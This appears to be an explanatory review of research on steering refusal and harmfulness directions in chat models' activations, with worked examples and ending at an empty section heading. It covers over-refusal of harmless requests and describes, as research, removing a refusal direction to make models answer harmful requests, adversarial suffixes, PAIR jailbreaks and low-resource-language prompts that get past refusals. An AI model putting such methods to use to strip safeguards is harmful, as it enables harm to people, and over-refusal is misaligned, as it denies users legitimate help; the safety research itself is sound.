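# Steering refusal and harmfulness directions in language models, and when it transfers across languages

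## How a concept is read from and written into a model's activations

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, while leaving its weights unchanged. Researchers have used it to steer refusal, which is when a chat model declines a request that would help someone do harm. Shifting the activations along a particular direction makes refusals more frequent, and the opposite shift makes them rarer. Most of the early work used English prompts. But someone whose request is refused in English can try again in Yoruba, so it matters whether a shift learned from prompts in one language has the same effect on prompts in another.

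### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, the smallest version has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, and the largest has 80 layers and 8,192. These figures come from Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, who also set out what a layer does. It computes an update from the token's own vector and the vectors of all earlier tokens, and it adds that update to what is already there:

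new vector = old vector + update

Since each layer only adds to the vector, the vector is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. From here on, "activation" means this vector for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final token's vector with a stored vector for each vocabulary entry (32,000 in Llama 2) and converts the results into probabilities for the next token. A change to an activation at a middle layer can therefore affect the output directly, because it remains part of the sum, and also through every later layer that takes the changed sum as input.

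Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token of a request is the first whose activations can reflect the whole request. In a chat model, more tokens follow it because developers wrap each message in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The markers are the same for every request, but their activations differ because each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens. The first word of the reply depends on the activation at the last marker. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for their directions at such positions, for instance at the marker that closes the user's turn in Llama 2.

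### Finding a direction and scoring a prompt

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes this as the hypothesis that a model encodes a concept as a direction in activation space, and that the concept's strength is how far an activation extends along that direction. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, traces the idea to word embeddings, the single-word vectors of the early 2010s. Researchers found that adding and subtracting these vectors could capture relations of meaning.

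To find a direction for harmfulness, one runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through the model, records the activation at the same layer and position each time, and averages each set. The difference-in-means direction is the harmful average minus the harmless average, scaled to length 1:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

This example uses two coordinates, though real activations have thousands. Suppose the harmful mean is (4, 3) and the harmless mean is (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction v is (0.6, 0.8).

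Averaging cancels out whatever varies at random from prompt to prompt, such as topic or length, but keeps every systematic difference between the two sets, which may include more than harm. If all the harmful prompts were commands and all the harmless ones were questions, the direction would partly reflect grammar. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that under superposition, where many features are packed into overlapping directions, a direction estimated from limited data can pick up factors that occur alongside the concept, even if the concept has a direction of its own.

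The score of an activation h is its dot product with v:

s = h · v

A new prompt at (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The harmful mean scores 4.8 and the harmless mean −0.2, so the midpoint is 2.3 and the new prompt falls slightly on the harmless side.

The AUC, short for "area under the curve", is usually used to measure how well the scores separate harmful from harmless prompts across a whole set. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three harmful prompts score 5, 3 and 2, and three harmless ones score 2.5, 1 and 0, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.89.

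AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 4 from all six leaves it at 0.89. But a fixed threshold of 2.7, which classified five of the six prompts correctly before the subtraction, classifies all six as harmless after it. A language can therefore have a high AUC even when its scores are far too low for anything that depends on their absolute size.

### Removing and adding a direction

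Scoring leaves the model alone. An intervention changes the activation and lets the run continue. Removal subtracts the part of the activation that lies along v:

h − v(v · h)

For the prompt at (2, 1) that part is 2 × (0.6, 0.8), or (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose score is 0. Addition shifts the activation by a chosen multiple λ of the direction:

h + λv

With λ = 3, the prompt moves to (3.8, 3.4) and its score rises to 5, a little above the average harmful prompt's score. A negative λ would move the prompt in the opposite direction.

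| Activation | Coordinates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful mean | (4, 3) | 4.8 |
| Harmless mean | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| The prompt | (2, 1) | 2 |
| The prompt after removal | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| The prompt after adding 3v | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 |

Removal and addition both leave the part of the activation at right angles to v unchanged, which is (0.8, −0.6) in the example, so one can hope to change a single property and keep the rest of the request intact. Removal sets every prompt's score to 0, so harmful and harmless prompts become indistinguishable along v. Addition raises every score by the same λ and preserves the gaps between them, so on its own it pushes harmless prompts towards refusal as much as harmful ones.

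In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues built a direction from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", by subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's. They then added this direction to the model's activations during later runs. Adding a direction for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2 XL (2019) raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. Later in 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues brought such techniques together in *Representation Engineering*, with separate methods for reading concepts and for controlling them, such as removing a concept by projection. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), researchers next averaged the differences over many examples to get a steadier direction.

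### Why a good score is not proof of control

A direction can predict a label without contributing to the associated behaviour. In 2023, Zou and colleagues sorted experiments by whether they show correlation or causation. Prediction accuracy, however high, shows only correlation. To show causation, an experimenter has to stimulate or suppress the signal and compare the output with a baseline. Removing the signal tests whether the behaviour depends on it, and restoring it after a full removal tests whether it is sufficient. They warned that what works for reading a concept may not work for controlling it.

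In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google chat model, 50 questions about invented things ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and 50 matched questions about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a linear classifier and the difference-in-means direction each separated the two groups perfectly (AUC 1.000). Yet adding the difference-in-means direction made the model decline less often and invent more answers. The direction that did make it decline came from the model's stored vocabulary vectors for words like "cannot", and was almost at right angles to the difference-in-means direction (cosine −0.06).

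There was a counterexample in the same model, which wrapped its JSON output in markdown code fences every time. One direction, again built from vocabulary vectors, separated fenced from unfenced output and, when added, removed the fences on all of the test queries. None of 100 random directions had any effect. Steering experiments need this control because a large enough push in an arbitrary direction can disrupt a model's text. Galeone and colleagues ran most of these experiments on one small model and on behaviours other than refusing harmful requests. For refusal in English, they cite earlier work in which one direction both detected and controlled the behaviour. Their result doesn't contradict that work, but it does mean that a direction's AUC is not enough to infer that the direction controls a behaviour.

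Removing a direction may have no effect if it predicts the behavior only weakly. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares the removal of three directions, each from a different model, that predicted whether the model would give way. The direction with the lowest quality score, 0.632, still predicted the label significantly better than chance, but removing it changed nothing, and neither did removing the one that scored 0.710. Removing the third, which scored 0.778, cut the rate at which the model flipped by 4.8 percentage points. The paper acknowledges that three models are too few to set a threshold, but the pattern suggests that a direction must predict the behavior much better than statistical significance requires before removing it has an effect.

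Steering is more likely to work along a direction that separates a concept's positive and negative examples well, although separation alone is not enough. Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples lay further apart along the difference-in-means line.

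Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer the most developed answer. They measure a concept's expression as the total probability of the next-token words that voice it; for refusal these would be words like "cannot" and "won't". For a small push along v, the change in that probability is approximately a product of three quantities:

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

Here J is the matrix that turns a small change in the activation into changes in the model's raw word scores, and r is a list with a 1 for each word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first term, capacity, is how much a move along v changes the output. The second, responsiveness, is how far the context allows the concept's words to gain probability. The last, alignment, is whether the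 change favours those words over others.

Shafran and Geva tested this on four models and 50 concepts. The effect of steering shrank by 84% when capacity was low and by 95% when responsiveness was low. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that adding a concept's direction suppressed the concept. They also retrained linear classifiers to use only the directions to which a model's output was most sensitive. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while median steering performance rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model. Much of what the unrestricted classifiers had relied on was evidently real information that the later layers hardly used. Difference-in-means directions had 26.4% more capacity than those from ordinary classifiers, which gives some justification for their popularity.

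### Why a direction might work in another language

The source language is the language a direction is learned from, and the target language is the language of the prompts it is applied to. Transfer between them would be unsurprising if models handled concepts in a form that does not depend on language. There is fair evidence that models do this, at least for simple words.

In an early study, Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 prompts with one obvious next word, such as a request to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese, and applied the model's final decoding step to its activations at every layer. In the largest version, no language dominated for the first 40 layers. The English word "flower" was more probable than the Chinese one from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers. Meta had trained the model on text that was 89.70% English.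 Wendler and colleagues think it more likely that the middle layers work with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages than that the model translates into English and back. Their method decodes activations without changing them, so its evidence is correlational.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, intervened with activation patching, which copies an activation from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another to see how the output changes. In one experiment on Llama 2 7B, the first prompt asked for "book" to be translated from German into Italian and the second for "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the activation of the prompt's final token, one layer at a time, over 200 such pairs. When they copied it at layers 0 to 11, the model still produced "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it produced "lemon"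 in Italian, and at later layers "book" in Italian. This suggests that the activation encoded the output language before the concept, so patching at layers 12 to 16 could change the language without changing the concept.

That still left open whether a concept's activation is tied to the language of the word that expressed it. To test this, Dumas and colleagues moved the copying to the last token of the word to be translated. They ran prompts for the same concept with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages, averaged the activations, and inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. The model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability than when they copied from a single language. If each language had its own version of "book", averaging should have muddled the concept. Averaging over different prompts in one fixed pair of languages did not produce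 the same gain, so averaging alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. They saw the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained to be multilingual.

The simplest account of these results treats an activation as a concept part plus a language part. If harmfulness worked that way, a difference-in-means direction would be the same in every language, because subtracting one average from another within a single language cancels the language part. If a second language shifts every activation in the earlier two-dimensional example by (−3, 1), the harmful mean becomes (1, 4) and the harmless mean (−2, 0). Their difference is still (3, 4), so the direction is still (0.6, 0.8), and AUC is unchanged. But every score is now lower by 1. A harmful prompt that scored 3 in the source language scores 2 in the target language, so a threshold kept at the old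 midpoint of 2.3 would classify it as harmless.

### Why transfer is not guaranteed

Dumas and colleagues note that they tested only very simple concepts, like "book" and "lemon", and none specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Harmfulness is much more complex, because whether a request is harmful depends on intent and consequences, and sometimes on local knowledge. If the target language encoded the difference between harmful and harmless along (4, −3) instead of (3, 4), the source direction would be at right angles to it and would separate the two groups of prompts no better than chance.

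Shafran and Geva found that the best direction for promoting a concept in one context transferred poorly to a different one. In early layers it had less than a tenth as much alignment as the second context's own best direction, and in later layers at most 0.4 times as much. Each direction was fitted to a single context, so one averaged over many prompts should transfer better, and the experiments did not test transfer between languages. Shafran and Geva also found that, as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to words that were already among the likeliest 2.5%. If that holds for refusal, steering a model to refuse in a language where it rarely refuses may have little effect, because the words of a refusal start out too improbable.

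Developers teach models to refuse in a later stage of training, with examples that are mostly in English. Dumas and colleagues point to earlier findings that safety training in English alone carries over to other languages, while Wang and colleagues cite studies in which it carried over poorly. From 2023 on, researchers also found that models often answered harmful prompts translated into low-resource languages, those with little text available for training, even though they refused the English originals. Both sets of findings can be true, because safety training may transfer well to some languages and poorly to others.

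When a model fails to refuse harmful requests in a low-resource language, its refusal rate doesn't show why. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) point out in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that a model gives the same answer whether it fails to represent a request as harmful or represents the harm but doesn't act on it. AUC on target-language prompts is evidence of whether the model represents the harm, but testing whether that representation still drives refusal requires intervening on the model's activations for those same prompts.

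## The refusal direction found in English

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used English prompts and found one direction in each of 13 open chat models that controls whether the model refuses. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The models date from 2023 and early 2024 and have all had successors, but the method remains the usual starting point for work on steering refusal, including the test in fourteen languages by Wang and colleagues.

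### Choosing a direction by its effect

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Arditi and colleagues took harmful instructions from four collections (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023 and HarmBench) and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday requests. They used 128 of each to compute candidate directions and another 32 of each to choose among those directions.

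Each combination of layer and template marker after the instruction gives its own difference-in-means direction. Arditi and colleagues chose among these candidates by testing their effect on the model, rather than by how well they separated the two sets. They kept the one whose removal most reduced refusal of the harmful validation prompts, considering only candidates that made the model likely to refuse harmless prompts when added and barely changed its output on those prompts when removed. This avoids a problem that Galeone and colleagues later documented, where a direction is perfect for detection but gives no control over the model's behavior. Because the chosen direction was the best of many candidates, the result needed confirming on fresh prompts.

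That test used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and another 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot". Since a reply can avoid those phrases and still be useless, Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, also rated whether each reply to a harmful instruction was safe. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals and made unsafe replies common. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the harmful instructions fell from 95% to 1%. Adding the direction made the models refuse most of the harmless instructions.

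### What the two results show

Removing this part of the activation shows that refusal depends on it, and adding more of it is enough to make the model refuse even when nothing in the request calls for it.

Arditi and colleagues also studied an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens found by automatic search that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing when added to a harmful prompt. The suffix lowered the activations' alignment with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless prompts, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. So even without steering, an attack that uses only text seems to work at least partly by suppressing the refusal direction.

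These experiments don't settle what the direction represents. If it encodes "this request is harmful", removing it should make the model treat a harmful request as innocent and answer, but the model should also answer if the direction encodes "decline now". Adding the direction doesn't distinguish the two either. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because doing so could be harmful, which might reflect a false belief about yoga or just the usual wording of a refusal. Arditi and colleagues write that "refusal direction" is a name of convenience and that the direction may represent harm or danger, or nothing with a simple description. Later experiments, which *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal.

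### The effect on general abilities

Removing the direction might stop refusals only because it damages the model broadly. To check this, Arditi and colleagues tested a permanently altered copy of each model that computes the same thing as the model with the direction removed. On tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics, the copies' scores stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of the originals for every model except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B.

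Scores did fall consistently on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common falsehoods. Some loss is unsurprising, because many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that chat models decline to discuss.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later measured the loss in seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Removing the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 percentage points. Removing directions they found by a different method lowered scores by 1.8 to 4.4 points and suppressed refusal about as well. Some of the loss therefore comes from other things the averaging picks up, which don't need to be removed to stop refusals.

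### Whole families of directions

That different method was part of an argument against the claim that only a single direction controls refusal. Arditi and colleagues had shown that one direction is enough to control refusal, but not that it is the only one. The difference-in-means method can return only one direction per layer and position.

Wollschläger and colleagues instead started from a random direction and adjusted it step by step with gradient descent, the procedure normally used to train neural networks. They rewarded a direction for producing refusals of harmless prompts when added, for producing answers to harmful prompts when removed, and for leaving answers to harmless prompts unchanged when removed. They then extended the search from single directions to cones. A cone starts from N directions b₁ to b_N at right angles to one another and contains every mixture of them with no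 negative weights:

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

With two such directions, the cone is the quarter-plane between them. The search excluded negative weights because every direction in the cone had to control refusal, and a negative weight could make one direction counteract another.

To test a cone, they drew 256 random directions from it and removed each in turn. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the weakest directions got worse as the cones gained dimensions, and did so faster in small models. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, with 5,120 numbers per token, supported larger cones than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, with 1,536. In Gemma 2 2B, adding dimensions beyond four brought no further benefit.

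A sceptic could reply that the directions in a cone are different handles on one mechanism. Two directions can be at right angles in one layer and still affect each other later, because the layers in between mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found exactly this. They trained a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers. So they set a stricter test, which they call representational independence. Two directions u and w pass if removing one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activation unchanged at every layer l:

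cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, u) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ after removing w, u), and the same with u and w exchanged

Several refusal directions passed, at least approximately. Each new direction had less effect than the last, but all had more effect than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, each additional direction removed suppressed refusal further, and removing four together suppressed it more than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not add to the suppression in this way, as one would expect if they were versions of the same direction.

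This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, although the combined test covers only one small model. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they optimised every direction towards the same target replies, so the search may have missed mechanisms that differ more.

### What safety training adds

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The average harmfulness of its replies to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then fitted a linear map to the change in the model's activations over this training and split the map into components at right angles to one another, ordered by size.

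The largest component predicted refusal well in the later layers, and removing it eliminated the refusals the model had learned from the training. The smaller ones responded to features of particular jailbreaks. One at layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical" and worked against refusal. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in jailbreaks that assign the model a role, and slightly favoured refusal.

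A third smaller component responded to prompts that combined an imaginary scenario with an instruction to begin the reply cheerfully. Such prompts are typical of PAIR, a technique in which a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target model answers. When Pan and colleagues removed that component, the model could no longer refuse PAIR prompts but still refused other kinds of jailbreak. Suppressing most of the smaller components while leaving the largest unchanged also reduced refusals.

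The smaller components therefore seem to contribute to a larger signal that determines the outcome. This challenges Arditi and colleagues less than the cones do. The method also detects only what the extra training changed, so it could miss how the model refuses plainly harmful requests, which it had already learned to do.

### Eleven reasons to decline

Chat models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two cover requests that the model cannot fulfil, either because it lacks the ability or because the request treats it as a human being. Two cover requests that are too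 incomplete or too vague to answer. The last is over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests.

The directions differ a good deal. An earlier version of the paper, Hawasly and Boughorbel (2026), lists the cosine similarity of every pair, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarity is 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and help with crimes, but only 0.13 between those for general safety and incomplete requests, and −0.06 between those for over-refusal and incomplete requests. Sampling noise cannot account for these differences, since directions that Joad and colleagues computed from different prompts of the same kind had similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99.

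Joad and colleagues then tested each direction by adding it while the model responded to 200 prompts, 100 that it should refuse and 100 that it should answer. They had chosen the prompts so that the unsteered model refused 50% of each group. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the general safety direction raised both refusal rates to 100%. The direction for requests that treat the model as human raised them to 100% and 97%, and the one for incomplete requests raised them to 92% and 94%. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B behaved similarly with most directions. They conclude that all eleven directions have the same effect, which is to make refusal more likely whether or not it is warranted.

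At these strengths the models refuse nearly everything, so the directions' effects can differ only a little. But Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at lower strengths, though the non-safety directions act a little more gradually. The exception is in Qwen 7B, where the direction for incomplete requests left refusals at 50% and 47%, almost where they began.

The kind of refusal did change with the direction. When a prompt requested help with a theft and the model was steered along the human-being direction, the response was that it was an AI and could not act in the world. With the incomplete-request direction, the response was that the request was unclear and needed more context. With the professional-advice direction, it was that the act was illegal, along with a disclaimer that the model was not a lawyer. Joad and colleagues used a language model to sort the refusals by type,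 with 25 prompts per direction. In Gemma, the refusals were based on inability every time for the human-being direction, and on safety or ethics every time for the general safety direction. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where safety was the most common reason even for the human-being direction.

Removing directions gave different results. This table shows the percentage of previously refused prompts that the model no longer refused after one direction was removed. It covers four of the eleven directions and one computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds.

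| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Help with crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Treating the model as human | 1.3 | 19.5 | 0.4 |
| Over-refusal | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Mixture of all eleven | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Most single-category directions had little effect, while the mixed direction removed most refusals in all three models. The low figures for general safety are puzzling because Arditi and colleagues had cut refusals in the same Llama 3 8B from 95% to 1% with a direction from harmful prompts. Joad and colleagues also write that removing the safety direction suppressed safety-style refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the 14.1% figure. Differences in method may explain the low figures, since Joad and colleagues used 32 prompts per class instead of 128, and one layer and position per model for all the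 directions. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods on the same prompts, so the low figures are weak evidence against a single safety direction.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out why different directions have similar effects. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In Gemma and Llama, they looked for features that were active more often when the model refused than when it complied. A small set of these features appeared across the eleven categories, but many appeared in only one or a few, such as a feature for legal disclaimers. Steering along the average of ten refusal features reproduced the effect of the original directions, while random features had a much weaker and less regular effect.

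### How one direction can be enough

One direction can control refusal even if several signals contribute to it, as long as the later layers add those signals up. For example, suppose that three perpendicular directions each represent a reason to refuse, and that the model refuses when their scores total at least 5. A harmful prompt scores (2, 2, 2), a total of 6, and a harmless one scores (0, 0, 0).

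Adding 6 along any of the three directions makes the model refuse the harmless prompt, though the choice of direction can still affect the reason it gives. Removing any one of them from the harmful prompt lowers the total to 4, so the model answers. Removing any mixture of the three with no negative weights also makes the model answer, because it lowers the total by at least 2. The three directions therefore span a cone in the sense of Wollschläger and colleagues, and an experimenter who found only one direction in it would see everything that Arditi and colleagues saw.

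If the model instead refuses at a total of 3, removing one direction is no longer enough, because the remaining 4 is still above the threshold. Removing two leaves 2, so the model stops refusing. Removing the average of the three directions, which here is the difference-in-means direction, leaves 0 and also stops refusal. This would explain why the mixed direction had a much larger effect than most of the directions combined in it in the experiment by Joad and colleagues, and why removing more independent directions together had a larger effect in Gemma 2 2B.

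Real models are more complicated than this example, and no experiment has shown that their later layers just add up reasons, but the example does show that the findings are compatible. The word "single" is accurate if it means that one well-chosen direction is enough to switch refusal on or off in the models tested, but not if it means that refusal has only one direction or mechanism.

### Newer and untested models

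There is less evidence from newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts the direction again in Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen3-8B, which is from a later generation than the 2024 models. It compares prompts the model refused with prompts it answered, and checks that the direction behaves as expected when added and when removed. This is a modest replication, since the check is a preliminary step in a study of multiple-choice questions.

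The evidence for several refusal directions comes from smaller models than the evidence for a single one. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters. The largest model in Wollschläger and colleagues' reported results has 14 billion, and the largest that Joad and colleagues tested has 9 billion. Joad and colleagues say they make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more, where extra circuitry might separate the directions. Arditi and colleagues also warn that their result may not hold for larger models or for proprietary ones, whose activations outsiders usually cannot read or change.

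Another gap in these studies is reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Of the models studied, only Qwen3-8B can do this. Hundreds of tokens may come between the template markers, where the direction is taken, and a reasoning model's decision to refuse, so a direction that controls the first word of a direct answer may not control that decision.

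## Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Arditi and colleagues could not say whether the refusal direction represents harm or only the decision to decline. Other researchers often assumed it represented harm, and that removing it would make the model judge a harmful request harmless. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and found a second direction, taken at an earlier token, that changes whether a model judges a request harmful.

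### The two token positions

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins. Activations at both positions can reflect the whole request, and only the template's closing markers separate the two positions.

When the closing markers were missing, the refusal rate on harmful prompts from AdvBench fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3. This suggested that a model might represent the harm by the end of the instruction and decide to refuse only at the markers, which was the reason for looking at the earlier position. The drop could have other causes, since a prompt without its markers is also an unusual input for a chat model.

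### Prompts that the model handles wrongly

Most prompts can't show whether harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, because models usually refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones. Testing this requires prompts the model got wrong, either harmful ones it answered or harmless ones it refused. For example, Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy.

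At each layer and position, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of harmful prompts that the model refused and of harmless prompts that it answered. They then compared each new activation h with the two averages:

margin = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

A positive margin means the activation lies closer to the refused harmful prompts. If a position encodes harm, harmful prompts that the model answered should have positive margins there, and harmless prompts that it refused should have negative ones. If the position encodes refusal, the signs should be reversed.

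The mistakes grouped mainly by harmfulness at the last token of the instruction in all three models. They grouped by refusal at the last token of the template, from the early layers onwards in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also checked the two tokens before the end of the instruction and the markers between the instruction's last token and the template's last token. Both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model only at the instruction's last token.

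Zhao and colleagues used different harmful prompts at the two positions in this comparison. For the earlier position, they could use prompts that a model answered when the closing markers were missing. For the later one, they needed prompts that it answered under the normal template. The models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so the researchers used another collection, Sorry-Bench. Part of the reversal might therefore reflect a difference between collections. The harmless prompts are a cleaner test because they all came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words in them, and they also showed the reversal.

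These are group averages, and individual prompts vary. When Zhao and colleagues averaged each prompt's margins over all of Llama 2's layers, the harmless prompts it refused had clearly low harmfulness margins. Many, but not all, of the harmful prompts it answered had positive margins. The model apparently answers some harmful requests because it doesn't represent them as harmful, and others even though it does.

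### Both directions cause refusals

Zhao and colleagues computed two directions, each as a difference in mean activations. The harmfulness direction is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts at the instruction's last token, and the refusal direction is the difference between refused and answered prompts at the template's last token. They then added each direction to the activations of harmless prompts, one layer at a time.

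Steering along the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of the harmless prompts, and steering along the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the harmfulness signal may contribute to a model's refusals but is not always enough to cause them by itself.

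The harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. This is low compared with the refusal direction's average cosine with the activations of refused prompts, which was 0.57 (for answered prompts it was −0.14). But it is only weak evidence that harmfulness and refusal are two concepts, because the directions come from different tokens, and the direction for any one concept might change between the last word of a request and a template marker.

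The steering result does not show that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, because steering along either direction caused refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues had already found families of directions that cause refusal, and the harmfulness direction could have been another of them. Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which a signal for harmfulness and a signal for refusal would produce different responses.

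### The reply-inversion task

The researchers start with an ordinary request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and rewrite it as a statement of what the user wants to do. They then ask the model whether the prompt could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Without steering, the model should answer "No" for a harmless request and "Certainly" for a harmful one.

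A model that judges a request harmful normally begins its reply with a refusal, but here it has to begin with a word of agreement. Adding a direction while the model answers the question about the lights should therefore change the answer to "Certainly" if the direction makes the request seem more harmful, but leave it as "No" if the direction only makes refusal words more likely.

The table shows the pattern in Qwen2.

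| Request | Answer without steering | Change to the activations | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Harmfulness direction added | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | "No" | Refusal direction added | Generally stays "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Harmfulness direction subtracted | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Refusal direction subtracted | Generally stays "Certainly" |

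Subtracting the refusal direction from a harmless request also tended to produce "Certainly". This is consistent with the direction mainly controlling whether the model uses words of refusal or of agreement. If the direction represented harm, subtracting it from a harmless request should have left the answer at "No". Zhao and colleagues found similar results with other wordings of the question and in Llama 3. They had to adapt the wording for Llama 3 because small models sometimes answered the original request instead of the question about it.

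This is stronger evidence than the clustering, which was only correlational, because changing the signal changed the model's answer. If the harmfulness direction were just another push towards refusal, adding it would have kept the answer at "No". It can't be a general push towards agreement either, because the same kind of direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests.

The comparison in the table is not fully controlled, because the two directions differ in content and Zhao and colleagues also added them to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm. They added the refusal direction to all the input tokens, including the template's markers, because it had almost no effect when they limited it to the instruction. A direction added to the final markers has a more immediate influence on the first word of the reply.

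Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They computed a harmful-minus-harmless direction at each of several token positions, then added each direction to the same tokens before the question. In both Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the instruction's last token changed more answers to "Certainly" than any other direction did.

Replications on newer models have had mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) added a harmfulness direction to Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B in a similar task and flipped 33% and 23% of the answers, respectively. In a second test on the Llama model, which used a random direction of the same size for comparison, the harmfulness direction flipped no answers and pushed replies towards "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on the Qwen model alone. Zhao and colleagues tested a different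 Llama model, but the causal evidence is still firmer for Qwen than for Llama.

### Different directions for different harms

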